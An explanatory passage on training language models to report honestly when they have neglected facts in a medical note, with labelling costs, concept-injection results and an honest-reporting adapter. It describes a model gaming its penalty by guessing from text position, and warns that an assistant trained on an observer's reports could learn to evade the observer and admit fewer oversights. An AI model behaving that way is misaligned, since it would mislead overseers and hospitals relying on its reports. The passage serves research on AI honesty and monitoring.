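Even with a balanced set of notes, the model may be able to guess from the text. Suppose it neglects 80% of the lines in the middle of a note and 20% of the lines elsewhere. If it states 80% for middle lines and 20% for the others, it reduces its average penalty from 0.25 to 0.16 without any information about the particular case.

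The remedy is to train on runs from the suppression test. These runs have identical text, so the model can reduce its penalty only by using information inside the network.

None of the training studies described here made a model faithfully report that it had left out a fact. The closest experiments use concept injection, where researchers know the correct answer because they inject the concept themselves. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model learned to name injected concepts and did only 7.5 percentage points worse on concepts absent from its training. Singh and colleagues warn that such fine-tuning may install a mechanism that works only for the trained task. A model trained on facts that researchers suppressed would likewise need testing on facts it overlooked without intervention.

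### What accurate labels cost

The simplest label requires two runs of the model, one with the line and one without, if the researcher can read the probability of approval directly. Labelling takes more work when nobody knows in advance which facts matter. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe the method that produced the data for the LessWrong post. They collect 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts and have a language model look for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause of each unexpected behaviour, and another model reviews the evidence. Using a cheaper model as the agent cut the cost by more than 90%.

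Labels for neglect take much more computation when the model reasons in writing before its verdict, because the researcher then has to estimate the probability of approval from repeated runs. Thirty runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a fall in approvals from 95% to 70%. Showing that the effect is smaller than 5 percentage points takes at least 103 runs of each version if the model approves about 95% of the time either way, and at least 455 if it approves about 70% of the time. These minimums assume the best case, in which the two observed rates are identical.

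Training on suppressed runs also requires access to the model's activations, which a hospital renting a commercial model doesn't have. The developer would have to do the training and check that it hadn't made the model's medical answers worse. The method in *Split Personality Training* avoids harming those answers by training a separate adapter to report honestly and switching it off while the model writes its main answer.

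The researchers who built the observer advise against using its reports to train the assistant, even when they are accurate, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. If a hospital penalised its model for every oversight it admitted, the next version might simply admit fewer. The hospital could still use the admissions to decide which notes to reformat.
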